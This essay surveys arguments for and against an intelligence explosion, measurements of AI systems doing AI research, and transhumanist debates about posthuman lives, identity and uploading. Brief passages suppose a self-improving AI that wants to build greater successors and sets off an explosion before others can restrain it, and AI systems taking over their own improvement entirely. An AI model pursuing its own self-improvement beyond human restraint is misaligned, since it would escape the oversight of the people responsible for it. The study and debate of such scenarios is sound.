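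The step from AI+ to AI++ needs a stronger assumption, the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a designer who is 10% cleverer can design a system that is 10% cleverer, every generation will be 10% cleverer than the one before. The 49th generation would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who started the series. Chalmers uses a hundredfold increase as an example of what might count as superintelligence.

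Calling one mind a hundred times as intelligent as another makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, and nobody has such a scale for intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. On a logarithmic scale, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 become 2, 3 and 4, so the explosion turns into steady growth. He responds by accepting only scales that fit our ordinary sense of how far apart minds are.

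Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires an ability that can be used to improve itself. Programming qualifies if better programmers can always write programs that program better still. The argument also requires that a second ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, will rise whenever the first rises far enough. Chalmers admits that whether this link holds is an open question for each ability. For example, he doubts that design skill goes with happiness, though he finds it a little more plausible that skilled designers could create happy systems.

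### What the size of each gain decides

Suppose a series of minds starts at 100 and the first round of design adds 10. How far the series rises then depends on how each gain compares with the one before it.

| Each gain compared with the last | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 119 | 120 | 120 |
| The same size | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| 1.1 times as large | 161 | 259 | 673 |
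| 1.2 times as large | 174 | 360 | 1,967 |

If each gain is half the last, the total never passes 120, which is about what an ordinary clever person scores on an IQ test. Equal gains produce linear growth. A ratio of 1.1 gives 10% growth in every round, which is the percentage form of the proportionality thesis. At 1.2, twenty rounds add about 1,870, and the growth rate rises from 10% a round towards 20%.

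Small differences in the ratio of each gain to the one before greatly change the outcome, and nobody has measured this ratio for minds above the human level. When the ratio is below 1, the gains add up to 10 ÷ (1 − ratio). A ratio of 0.9 therefore takes the series from 100 to 200, and a ratio of 0.99 takes it to 1,100. Diminishing returns would stop the series near the human level only if they set in quickly.

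Gains can also keep shrinking while their total grows without limit. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) gives the example of the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on, which eventually exceeds any number. He is answering the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who had argued a year earlier that even an endless series of improvements might change a machine's intelligence by only a limited amount. The mathematics is right, but the series grows very slowly. If the gains from a starting point of 100 were 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, the total would reach 200 only after 12,367 rounds. At two rounds a year, that would take more than six thousand years.

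Chalmers expects ratios at least as high as his thesis requires. He thinks a 10% improvement in intellectual ability would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to an improvement of more than 10% in the next generation. As an example, he says Alan Turing was only somewhat better at designing things than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. This example is weaker than it looks, because Konrad Zuse in Germany and several teams in Britain and America were building computers at about the same time. The world would have had computers without Turing, perhaps a few years later.

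A teacher who heard the argument at Berkeley suggested a parallel, which Chalmers repeats in his reply to critics. A "superteacher" who surpassed all existing teachers would also be better at training teachers, so there should be a "teaching explosion". No such explosion has happened. Chalmers thinks the parallel may fail because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and because pupils' brains have limits that a machine's designer need not accept. He still calls the proportionality thesis the key issue, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it.

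### How long each round takes

The table shows the number of rounds, but an explosion also has to be fast. Each round of embryo selection would take about twenty-five years, because the selected children must grow up before they can improve the method. Twenty rounds would therefore take around five hundred years. AI companies have lately released new models every few months, and if a model generation takes six months, twenty rounds would take around ten years. Genetic selection could have a high ratio and still change little within anyone's lifetime, which is one reason most of the debate is about machines.

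If designers become faster, the rounds may also become shorter. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, set out this "speed explosion" in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a compact version in 1996. If doubling the speed of computers takes two years of work by designers who are themselves computers, the second doubling takes only one calendar year, the third six months and the fourth three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to four years, by which time infinitely many doublings would have taken place. Chalmers notes that physics rules this out, but he thinks the process could still go far beyond human speed. The argument also assumes that only thinking takes time. If every generation of chips needed three months in a factory that did not get faster, the interval could never fall below three months.

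Yampolskiy lists other advantages machines would have as researchers. They would not need sleep, and their owners could copy them, edit their code and add memory or processors. Copying probably matters most, because a company that had trained one competent AI researcher could run as many copies as it had chips for.

Chalmers thinks that speed and numbers might almost be enough for superintelligence, even if minds could not become much cleverer than ours. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, and ranks it at least as far above us as we are above dogs. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the being would have to work about that many times as fast as the whole team. The project also had to build huge plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and quicker physicists would not have made the plants run faster.

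Like Bostrom, Walsh doubts that thinking faster would make a dog much cleverer. Yampolskiy answers that a dog with thousands of years to practise might learn to play decent chess, but nobody can test this. A better answer is that the argument starts with human-level minds, which already play chess and write programs. In 2015 Yampolskiy had drawn a more useful distinction between a machine that buys more of the same memory and one that invents a faster kind. He counts only the second as recursive self-improvement, because buying memory does not make the machine better at improving itself.

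### Reasons to expect shrinking gains

In his 2017 essay, François Chollet argued that intelligence cannot explode because it depends on its environment. Like Henrich, he thought that people owe most of their abilities to their culture, so a better brain in the same surroundings would not achieve vastly more. No individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own, and Chollet saw no reason why an individual machine should. He thought that civilisation as a whole builds such minds, slowly, and that science already improves itself without exploding. Scientific progress has stayed roughly steady even though the number of scientists has multiplied.

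Chollet is right that individuals owe much to their surroundings, but surroundings do not explain everything, because a chimpanzee raised in a human family does not learn to read. Chalmers answers a similar objection by saying that if intelligence requires a body and a culture, engineers can supply both. A million copies of an AI researcher, reading everything that people have written and checking one another's work, would be much more like a civilisation than a lone genius. But if progress depends on the whole of civilisation, a machine that beats the best human designer would speed progress up only a little until machines also did much of civilisation's research.

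Chollet's remark about science leads to a stronger objection. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2022), disputes the claim that self-improving systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argues that this claim rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, which neither Chalmers nor Bostrom justifies. Good ideas usually get harder to find. Moore's law held for decades, but by the 2010s keeping it going took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also notes that steady gains in tasks such as chess have needed exponential growth in computing power.

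This is good evidence against constant percentage gains from a fixed team of designers, but weaker evidence against a process in which the number of designers grows. The chip industry took forty years to hire and train eighteen times as many people, whereas a company with spare chips could start eighteen copies of an AI researcher in an afternoon. Those copies would still need chips for their own experiments, and factories to make the chips.

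Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looks for the obstacle in the tasks themselves. He starts from a formula of Bostrom's:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. A system that works on itself puts in more effort as it gets more intelligent. If its resistance stays the same, its intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that resistance might rise too, because a system will make the easiest improvements first. If each additional unit of intelligence adds 2 units of effort and 1 unit of resistance, the rate of growth approaches 2 units a year and never exceeds it.

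He then considers prediction, which he thinks every kind of intelligence needs. A system that predicts by Bayes' rule combines its starting beliefs with data. It can calculate more accurately only until its calculations are exact, and faster only up to the limit of its hardware. Only data can justify changing its starting beliefs, and it has to get that data from the outside world. Benthall concludes that a machine could not cause an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own code, and that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who controls data.

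Benthall shows that there are limits but not that they are near. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that by 2026 better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700. Programmers evidently had a lot of room for improvement on given hardware, and nobody knows how much is left. Benthall's argument does show that a system with a fixed set of chips and data would eventually run out of improvements, but it doesn't show the same for a company that can buy more of both.

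Walsh's other main objection is that being good at a task differs from being good at getting better at it. A chess program that beats every human cannot write a chess program. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence would by definition surpass people at AI research as well, and would improve its successors as far as the laws of nature allow. But this assumes that a superintelligence already exists, and Walsh doubts that a slightly superhuman machine would ever lead to one. Yampolskiy calls this objection probably the strongest of Walsh's, since nobody knows whether such improvement is possible.

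### AI systems doing AI research

AI systems now do a good deal of the work of AI companies, so researchers can start to measure the loop that Good imagined. Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to make progress speed up, without any growth in staff or computing power. They think it depends on the product of three quantities:

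return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability.

Each is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. If their product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. Below 1, progress continues, but its percentage rate falls unless people keep adding staff and chips.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Suppose a company's researchers make its training algorithms three times as efficient. They estimate that the next model will then score about 7 points higher with the same computing power. If each point makes research 9% more productive, research becomes about 1.8 times as productive. In recent years, efficiency has grown in proportion to research effort, so this should eventually make the algorithms about 1.8 times as efficient. That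 is less than the original tripling, so each round of gains would be smaller than the last. The loop would sustain itself only if each point made research about 15% more productive.

The 9% figure is Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared, and they stress how uncertain it is. It relies on what engineers say about their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly 4 times for its own staff. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not accelerating by itself at present, but that AI's effect on research has been growing and could soon cross the threshold.

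The AI industry as a whole could also cross the threshold even if no single company does. According to the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this can happen when improvements spread between organisations and make the whole field self-amplifying. In the same model, the field can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can be rapid even if the field is not self-amplifying.

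Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from inside a company, though they concern its own products. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which an AI system gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Claude was also writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

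The share of the work that AI does doesn't show how much faster the work gets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic could not review the code as quickly as Claude wrote it, so review became the new constraint. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole job can go. If 80% of a job becomes instantaneous and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole job is only five times as fast, and no further progress on the 80% will help.

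Scores on general measures of AI ability have not started rising much faster either. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch index in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is a gain of about 16 points a year, compared with an average of 14 since September 2024 according to another Epoch page. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose at least twenty-six-fold during the last few months of that period. The effect may not have appeared in released models yet, or AI may be helping to maintain a pace that would otherwise have slowed as the problems got harder.

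AI also helps some kinds of research more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing programs run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. This could cause a spurt of progress that soon stops. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each use 50 units of computing. If AI cuts the computing needed for one of them by a factor of a thousand and cannot improve the other, the total falls from 100 units to about 50 and then stays there.

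The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues fits this pattern. Their agents handled the engineering but reached results that the original researchers rejected. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the outcome was similar when they repeated one of the two cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two cases are very few, but the agents failed at the part of research that is hardest to check, judging which results deserve belief.

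Even a lasting acceleration might be narrow. AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms without improving much at medicine, teaching or running a business, because the data for those fields might run short. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, but he suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make any explosion an interesting one. A narrow explosion would not produce superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, which requires superiority in practically every field.

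### Defeaters and the claim that it is inevitable

Ray Kurzweil presents the result as inevitable. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information is stored, first in atoms, then in DNA, brains, and hardware and software. In the fifth epoch, technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth, superintelligence spreads through the universe. He expects machine intelligence to be indistinguishable from human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and the "Singularity" to arrive by 2045.

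The philosopher Benjamin Ross argues in his dissertation *Transhumanism* (2019) that Kurzweil's six epochs, which lead to a final redemption, are closer to religious faith than to science. He thinks the title of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* echoes John the Baptist. Part of his case is now out of date. He complained of a lack of progress in AI, and his main example was Sophia, a robot whose televised conversations were mostly scripted. AI has improved a great deal since 2019, and Kurzweil's date for human-level AI looks less fanciful than it did.

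Ross's objection to inevitability doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. Kurzweil chose his epochs in hindsight, and their succession is no evidence that another will follow. Kurzweil's argument from trends also differs from Good's. Growth in computing power at a constant rate would not by itself lead minds to design better minds, and an intelligence explosion could start even if chips stopped improving.

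Chalmers avoids claiming inevitability by adding "absent defeaters" to each of his premises. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He describes two sorts:

- Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money.
- Motivational defeaters are a lack of will or active opposition. People might not want to build such machines, governments might ban them, or the machines might decide that creating successors was not in their interest.

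He considers motivational defeaters the most likely, but expects them to be hard to maintain. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government might try to prevent such machines, most thought it would not, because a foreign power would then probably build them first. A single AI+ that strongly wanted to create greater ones could also set off the explosion, if it came before any others that might restrain it.

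The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises the three possible futures that Anthropic describes in its June 2026 essay. Progress might stall because chips or energy run short, AI might make small companies enormously productive while people still set the direction, or AI systems might take over their own improvement entirely. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no sign of the trend flattening, and it places itself on the second path. It also called for a worldwide mechanism, which each side could verify, to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced systems. Verification would address the worry that the West Point cadets raised, since a government that could see its rivals had stopped would have less reason to continue.

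## The value of a posthuman life to the one who lives it

Transhumanists who want people to change themselves, and not only to build a successor, need to show that a posthuman life would be good for the person living it. Bostrom's 2008 paper argues that some posthuman lives would be very good and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman. The second claim needs its own argument. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than an ordinary man whom Bostrom calls Joe Bloggs, and Bloggs may agree. But if Bloggs had to lose his memories, skills and character to become Haydn, he would no longer exist to benefit from that life.

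Bostrom separates how well a life goes from how much the person matters morally. Someone who dies at 15 after poverty, isolation and a painful illness has had a worse life than someone who has 80 happy years, but both have the same moral status. Posthumans could therefore have better lives than humans without having higher moral status.

### From a sore knee to a 170th birthday

Bostrom asks the reader to imagine changing gradually. At first your knee stops hurting, names come to mind when you need them, and you hear structure in music that you used to miss. You give up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone in a jazz band and write a novel. You stop spending weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football, and you and some new friends start a group to help political prisoners.

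Bostrom then points out that some humans already reach this range. Next he jumps to your 170th birthday, with its new arts and a game that combines dance, humour and virtual reality and is more fun than anything in your first hundred years. The early part is persuasive because most readers know someone who plays in a band or remembers names. The later part can only describe the new pleasures by comparing them with familiar ones, as with music that is as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak. Bostrom admits that our ability to imagine such a life soon runs out.

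Bostrom supports the story by arguing that people already value health, cognition and emotional capacity highly. The evidence is best for health. Economists can estimate how much people value their lives from the extra pay they demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $700 a year to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, employers pay them a total of $7 million extra for each expected death. Bostrom cites a review in which the median estimate for American workers in their prime was about $7 million.

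He gives particular weight to what old people want, because they know what it is like to be old. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41% would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. Healthy people often guess badly about such things. Many say that life would not be worth living if they became paraplegic, but most people who have become paraplegic find that it is.

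In one survey, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or older, but 64% later said that reaching 100 would be worth it if that meant a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. Bostrom suspects that people took the first question as an invitation to show that they had come to terms with death. A simpler explanation is that the first question asked for an answer based on people's own expectations of old age, which usually include illness, while the second described a way of life that sounds healthy.

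As evidence that people already value better cognition, Bostrom points to government spending on schools and to people drinking coffee to stay alert. For emotion, he notes that people meditate, fight their phobias and try to become kinder. He also thinks there may be valuable emotions that no human brain can produce. Adults can't easily explain to a young child why they make such a fuss about romantic love, and we may be in the child's position with respect to those emotions.

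### The step beyond the human range

All this evidence concerns capacities that some people already have. To extend the case beyond them, Bostrom argues that the desire for more ability does not fade as people get more of it. A hundred dollars means much less to a millionaire than to a poor person, but gifted musicians usually work harder at improving than people with no ear for music. Money and fame explain part of this, but he guesses that the pattern would hold even among prisoners in lifelong solitary confinement who had books, paints and instruments. If every gain up to the human maximum is rewarding, it would be strange if the next gain beyond it were worthless.

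Bostrom says that his claim that gifted people want more of their ability rests on anecdotes and his own observations. He also concedes that some of them may have become gifted because they always wanted to be, in which case their desire for more reflects what they wanted from the start, not something they discovered about the ability's value.

Another problem is that human activities suit people whose bodies and abilities fall within the human range. Extra height helps a basketball player, up to the height of the tallest people alive. But a player four metres tall, whose head is well above the three-metre hoop, would gain nothing from growing taller and would ruin the game for everyone else. Bostrom can answer that giants should invent their own game. He assumes throughout that posthumans live among other posthumans, in a society adapted to them as ours is to us. That is reasonable for his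 purpose, but it leaves out the first people to change. In Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*, for example, an operation turns a bakery worker with a learning disability into a genius, and his workmates sign a petition to get rid of him.

Bostrom's other argument starts from his picture of human lives as a small part of a much larger range of possible lives, rather than extrapolating from human desires. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that such a large country probably has resources of enormous value.

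The large range of possible posthuman lives is a good reason to believe that some of them would be very good. But a larger range presumably contains worse lives too. A couple with a thousand embryos could expect a higher top score than a couple with ten, but also a lower bottom score. More options help only those who can tell the good from the bad, which is hard to do when nobody has seen a posthuman life.

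### Staying the same person

If becoming posthuman destroyed you, it would not benefit you, however happy the being that replaced you. Bostrom thinks that staying healthy for longer carries no such danger. If a doctor were going to stop your ageing tonight, you might fear that the treatment would fail and kill you, but not that its success would kill you.

The bioethicist Walter Glannon disputes the value of very long lives. He thinks we have reason to care about a future self only if it will remember our present life and our present plans reach that far, and he doubts that these links could last 200 years. Suppose people lose half of their remaining memories of any period every 40 years. After 200 years, they would have about 3% of them left. But at every point they would still have half of their memories from 40 years earlier, so the chain of overlapping memories would never break. The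 philosopher Derek Parfit called the direct links connectedness, which Glannon requires, and the overlapping chain continuity. Bostrom replies that people could have projects lasting centuries and that better memory would prevent the forgetting. He adds that Glannon's view would make it undesirable for small children to grow up, since they have no plans for their forties and will forget being small.

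Bostrom relies heavily on this comparison with growing up. By a strict standard of identity, he argues, a person might not survive becoming posthuman, but a child doesn't survive becoming an adult either, and nobody thinks that is a disaster. By a looser standard, both survive. The argument works for changes no greater than growing up, but someone could choose a standard in between, by which an adult is the same person as the child she was, but a mind that had grown as far again, or ten times as far, would be someone else.

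Bostrom accepts that the details matter for radical changes to thinking and feeling. He thinks the case for survival is strongest under seven conditions:

- the changes add or improve capacities without taking any away
- they happen gradually
- the person freely and competently chooses each step
- she can still use her old capacities from time to time
- she keeps her memories and many of her basic desires
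- she keeps many of her relationships
- the change makes sense as part of her life story

He does not think all seven are necessary. People survive migration, a new career and religious conversion, and he sees no reason to set a stricter standard for technology.

### Surviving as an upload

Bostrom's 2005 paper lists some attractions of becoming an upload, such as being able to make back-up copies of yourself and travel at the speed of light as a transmission. But a back-up protects you from death only if the copy would be you.

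If a scanner read your brain without harming it and a computer ran the result, you would still be there, so the copy would seem to be someone else, like a twin with your memories. If the scanner destroyed your brain as it read it, the copy would be made in the same way, and it is hard to see how killing you could turn the copy into you. David Chalmers sets out this argument in his 2010 paper on the singularity, but he also gives an argument that you could survive the move to a computer. If surgeons replaced 1% of your brain with computer parts each month, there would be no particular month in which you plausibly died. He regards gradual replacement as the safer method.

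Parfit thought people worry too much about whether an uploaded copy would really be them. In his view, what matters is that someone in the future will have your memories, intentions and character, and this can be true even if there are two such people, who can't both be you. Someone who agrees with Parfit could look forward to uploading, but someone who thinks a person is a living animal could not, because no animal moves into the computer. No experiment could settle which view is right, since either way the copy would remember going in for the upload and sincerely report that it had survived.

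Bostrom's view in 2005 was close to Parfit's in one respect. He wrote that strict survival isn't everything, and that people might be satisfied if some parts of themselves flourished, even if they were no longer the same person. He compared this to an old question in Christian theology, whether a soul that has lost its bodily attributes on the way to heaven is still the person who died.

### People left behind

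Mr Bloggs might also have a reason to stay human if he is devoted to his wife and one of her deepest wishes is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that the change could then be bad for him, but treats him as a special case, because most people have no such commitment and could carry out most of their projects better with greater powers.

Bostrom's own story suggests that the problem is more common. The enhanced person drops his friends from the pub because he has come to prefer other company. Bostrom presents this as an improvement, and the enhanced person would agree, but before the enhancement, when he still loved those weekends, he would have seen it partly as a loss. Some commitments also involve living on similar terms. If a couple promise to grow old together and one of them stops ageing, he can't keep the promise, though he can still nurse her.

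### Agar and the human scale

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which improves people to levels within or close to what humans can now reach, but rejects radical enhancement. In a review of Agar's 2014 book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, Blackford notes that Agar admits the boundary is vague and builds his case on clear examples. A drug that let a sprinter run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds would be hard to classify, but Blackford thinks technology that let someone run like a cheetah would indisputably be radical.

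Agar contrasts two ways of judging an enhancement. One is the objective ideal, under which its value depends on how much it increases a capacity. The other, which he prefers, is the anthropocentric ideal, under which people should judge it by human standards, so a larger improvement may be worth less to them than a smaller one. He calls the underlying view species relativism, meaning that experiences that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another.

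Nicholas Agar argues that radical enhancement could weaken what he calls veridical engagement, the ability to imagine accurately what someone else is doing or feeling. John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, discusses the argument in *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014). A weekend jogger can roughly imagine being Usain Bolt in the last twenty metres of a race, which is partly why she cares about his record. She can't do this with a cheetah. By the same reasoning, people with radically enhanced minds might lose touch with the achievements of ordinary humans, including their own earlier ones. Bostrom answers a similar worry by saying that a person who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs. That is true of many people, but adults do lose interest in some simpler pleasures, such as noughts and crosses.

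Blackford doubts that all humans share a rich set of values. People everywhere want security and love their children, but beyond that even the citizens of one country disagree deeply. The shared values might also include a wish to escape human limits. Agar concedes that people want longer lives and greater abilities, but he fears that radical enhancement would serve these values at the expense of others.

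He gives the example of long life, predicting that people who did not age would become so afraid of accidents that they would hardly dare to do anything. If they had a 1 in 1,000 risk of accidental death each year, they could expect to live another thousand years on average, so every car journey would put about twenty times as many years at stake as it does for someone now who expects to live another fifty. Aubrey de Grey, a well-known campaigner for life extension, makes the same prediction and admits to being afraid of driving. Blackford suspects that this fear is particular to de Grey. Young people already have the most years to lose, but they are not generally careful drivers.

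### Goods that need limits

In the *Odyssey*, the nymph Calypso offers Odysseus immortality if he will stay with her. He chooses to go home to his wife Penelope, though he admits that she is less beautiful. In "Transcending Humanity" (1990), Martha Nussbaum discusses this choice and argues that much of what we admire makes sense only for beings with limits. Courage requires having something to lose, and a footrace is no achievement for a god who can be anywhere at once. She thinks people should try to surpass themselves within a human life.

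Bostrom replies to an objection of this kind that "a posthuman could be vulnerable, dependent, and limited." By his definition, a posthuman needs only one greatly enhanced capacity. Someone who stays healthy for 300 years can still lose a child, die in an avalanche or fail to solve a problem in physics. Nussbaum's argument therefore has more force against immortality with unlimited back-ups than against most of what Bostrom recommends.

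Other critics think an ability is worth less if it comes from a pill or an operation instead of effort. Bostrom accepts this for an Olympic medal, whose value depends on how the athlete won it, but he compares posthuman capacities to health, which people value however they came by it. He seems right about capacities but less clearly right about achievements. Being able to read is just as useful if it was easy to learn, but taking a helicopter to the top of a mountain doesn't count as climbing it.

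The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would eventually become unbearably boring. Blackford cites Nussbaum's later suggestion that the argument may reflect Williams's temperament more than the nature of immortality. He also cites Richard Momeyer's reply that the world is too varied for anyone to exhaust, and that desires such as hunger renew themselves. Bostrom answers that he recommends the capacity to live for a very long time, and anyone who had it could stop using it.

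### Flourishing as a human being

Susan Levin, who criticised transhumanists for treating reason as a separate faculty, proposes virtue ethics in place of their programme. In this tradition, which goes back to Aristotle, living well means exercising virtues such as courage, justice and practical wisdom over a whole life and among other people. What counts as flourishing depends on what kind of creature one is. Levin thinks that people who want better lives should work on character, education and the communities that shape them. Aristotle doubted that we would wish our friends to become gods, because they would no longer be our friends, and he remarked that nobody would choose to have every good thing if it meant becoming someone else.

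Bostrom's version of the objection is that it would not be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron. He replies that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend partly on what they care about, whereas a clover "needs" water only in the sense that a clock needs winding. People also have no single function. A farmer may also be a mother and a singer, and farming now doesn't mean she should remain a farmer. Similarly, a human being has a reason to sleep, but that is no reason to refuse to become someone who doesn't need to.

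He also does not think that biology supplies a purpose worth having. If the purpose of a man's life were to spread his genes, his best plan would be to donate as much sperm as possible to fertility clinics. If the purpose of life were to exercise reason, as many followers of Aristotle have held, better reasoning would serve that purpose. Levin would disagree with that last point, because improving reasoning alone might upset its harmony with emotion and character.

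The bioethicist Leon Kass raises a related objection, which Corby (2024) quotes with approval in *An Innate Despair*. Kass asks how anyone will know what counts as an improvement if human nature no longer sets a standard of what is good. Corby concludes that without such a standard, transhumanists can speak only of change. Blackford answers with Allen Buchanan's point that we already judge human nature to be a mixture of good and bad. To condemn our cruelty and admire our kindness, we must be using a standard at least partly independent of human nature. This answer works well for traits we know, but it gives much less guidance about emotions that nobody has ever felt.

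### The land of Cockaigne

The philosopher Michael Hauskeller argues in *Reinventing Cockaigne* (2012) that transhumanists offer much the same dream as medieval poems about Cockaigne, a land where the walls are made of sausages, nobody falls ill and nobody disapproves of sex. He quotes Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", whose posthuman author compares the best moments of a human life to a climb of eight kilometres and his own happiness to an ascent of a million light years. Another of his examples is David Pearce's prediction that love, music and sex will all surpass anything we can now imagine. Hauskeller also sees the alchemists as forerunners of transhumanism, since they hoped that a substance that would turn base metal into gold would also bring wisdom and endless life.

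Hauskeller admits that some transhumanist arguments are sophisticated, but he claims that they persuade people mainly through these pictures, even though we know very little about what it would be like to be posthuman. A hope's origin in old stories is no evidence that it is false, since people told stories about flying long before there were aeroplanes. But he is right that we have little evidence about what posthuman life would be like. Bostrom simply stipulates in his story that each day is a joy. He formally defends the claim that some posthuman lives would be very good, but a reader can easily come away believing that any posthuman life we are likely to get would be very good.

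Some transhumanists are happy to be called utopians, and Danaher's *In Praise of Objectivism, Optimism and Utopianism* argues that they should be. Danaher is answering Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, a philosopher who is sympathetic to transhumanism but prefers to promise less. In *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, Sorgner says the case for surpassing humanity rests mainly on the claim that people with greater abilities and longer health will rate their own lives more highly. When describing his own goal, he would rather speak of constantly overcoming himself than of becoming posthuman. He supports biotechnology because vaccines, anaesthetics and antibiotics have already done so much good.

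### Wanting to want something

Sorgner's premise is about how enhanced people would rate their lives, but a human deciding whether to change needs to know whether an enhanced life would be good by standards she has reason to accept. Bostrom looks for the answer in a theory by the philosopher David Lewis. As Bostrom summarises it, something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible.

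The theory defines a person's values by what they would want to want, because desires alone are a poor guide to them. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish he didn't, in which case smoking isn't one of his values. A student who finds string quartets dull may wish she liked them. If she would still wish this once she knew them well, they are already one of her values.

Bostrom can therefore answer Agar that someone who becomes posthuman need not swap human values for alien ones. Some posthuman goods may already be values for us, even though we can't yet appreciate them, because we would want them if we knew them properly. He says the right way to favour human beings is to help them realise their ideals, some of which may lie beyond what human biology allows.

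Bostrom accepts that the theory explains how such values are possible but does not show that there are any. Even the wisest and oldest people alive are not perfectly rational or informed, and better acquaintance might change their minds.

It is also doubtful that a human being could become perfectly acquainted with a posthuman life and remain the same judge. To know what posthuman music is like, you might need posthuman hearing, memory and emotions, and by then your wants would have changed too. If you then wanted to go on wanting the music, this might be because you had discovered its value, or because the changes had given you a taste for it. On Lewis's theory, we should consult you under ideal conditions, but in this case meeting those conditions would make you a different judge.

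### Choosing for someone you will become

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). As Blackford explains, an experience is transformative in her sense if you can know what it is like only by having it and if it changes the standards by which you judge it. In her most vivid example, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and say they love it, but they can't explain it to a human. Having a child is a more everyday example.

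Numbers make the difficulty clearer. Suppose that, by your present values, staying as you are scores 6 and changing scores 4. By the values you would have afterwards, staying scores 2 and changing scores 9. If you give your later values a weight of *w* and your present ones 1 − *w*, the totals are

staying: 6(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 6 − 4*w*

changing: 4(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 4 + 5*w*.

Changing is the better choice whenever *w* is more than about 0.22, but the ordinary theory of rational choice does not determine *w*. It can't be 1, because then any change that made you pleased with the result would be worth making. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (1956), for example, the duplicates that have replaced the townspeople recommend their calm existence without love or ambition. And *w* can't be 0, because then no child would have a good reason to grow up into an adult with different tastes.

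Paul suggests people should decide by asking whether they want to discover what their new life and new self will be like. Blackford thinks we have to choose by our present values, but that these usually include some openness to change. A medical student knows roughly how doctors think and wants to become like them. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, and contrasts it with the open-ended trip of a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself". Radical enhancement would be more like the trip, but riskier, because nobody has done it before and so there is no one to ask.

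Both Blackford and Bostrom therefore recommend going in small steps. People who had been moderately enhanced could describe the experience to those considering the next stage, so each choice would be better informed. But each generation might be glad of the last change and in favour of one more, and the steps could still lead to a life that everyone at the beginning would have refused.

### Roden's disconnection

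The philosopher David Roden thinks the gap could be wider still. In his essay outline *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, he avoids the word "enhancement" because it implies that human and posthuman abilities can be measured on the same scale. A technology might give our descendants a new way of representing the world and make language useless to them. They would then have lost one distinctively human capacity and gained another for which we have no concept. Roden's "descendants" include children, artificial minds, uploads and anything else that human beings and their technology produce.

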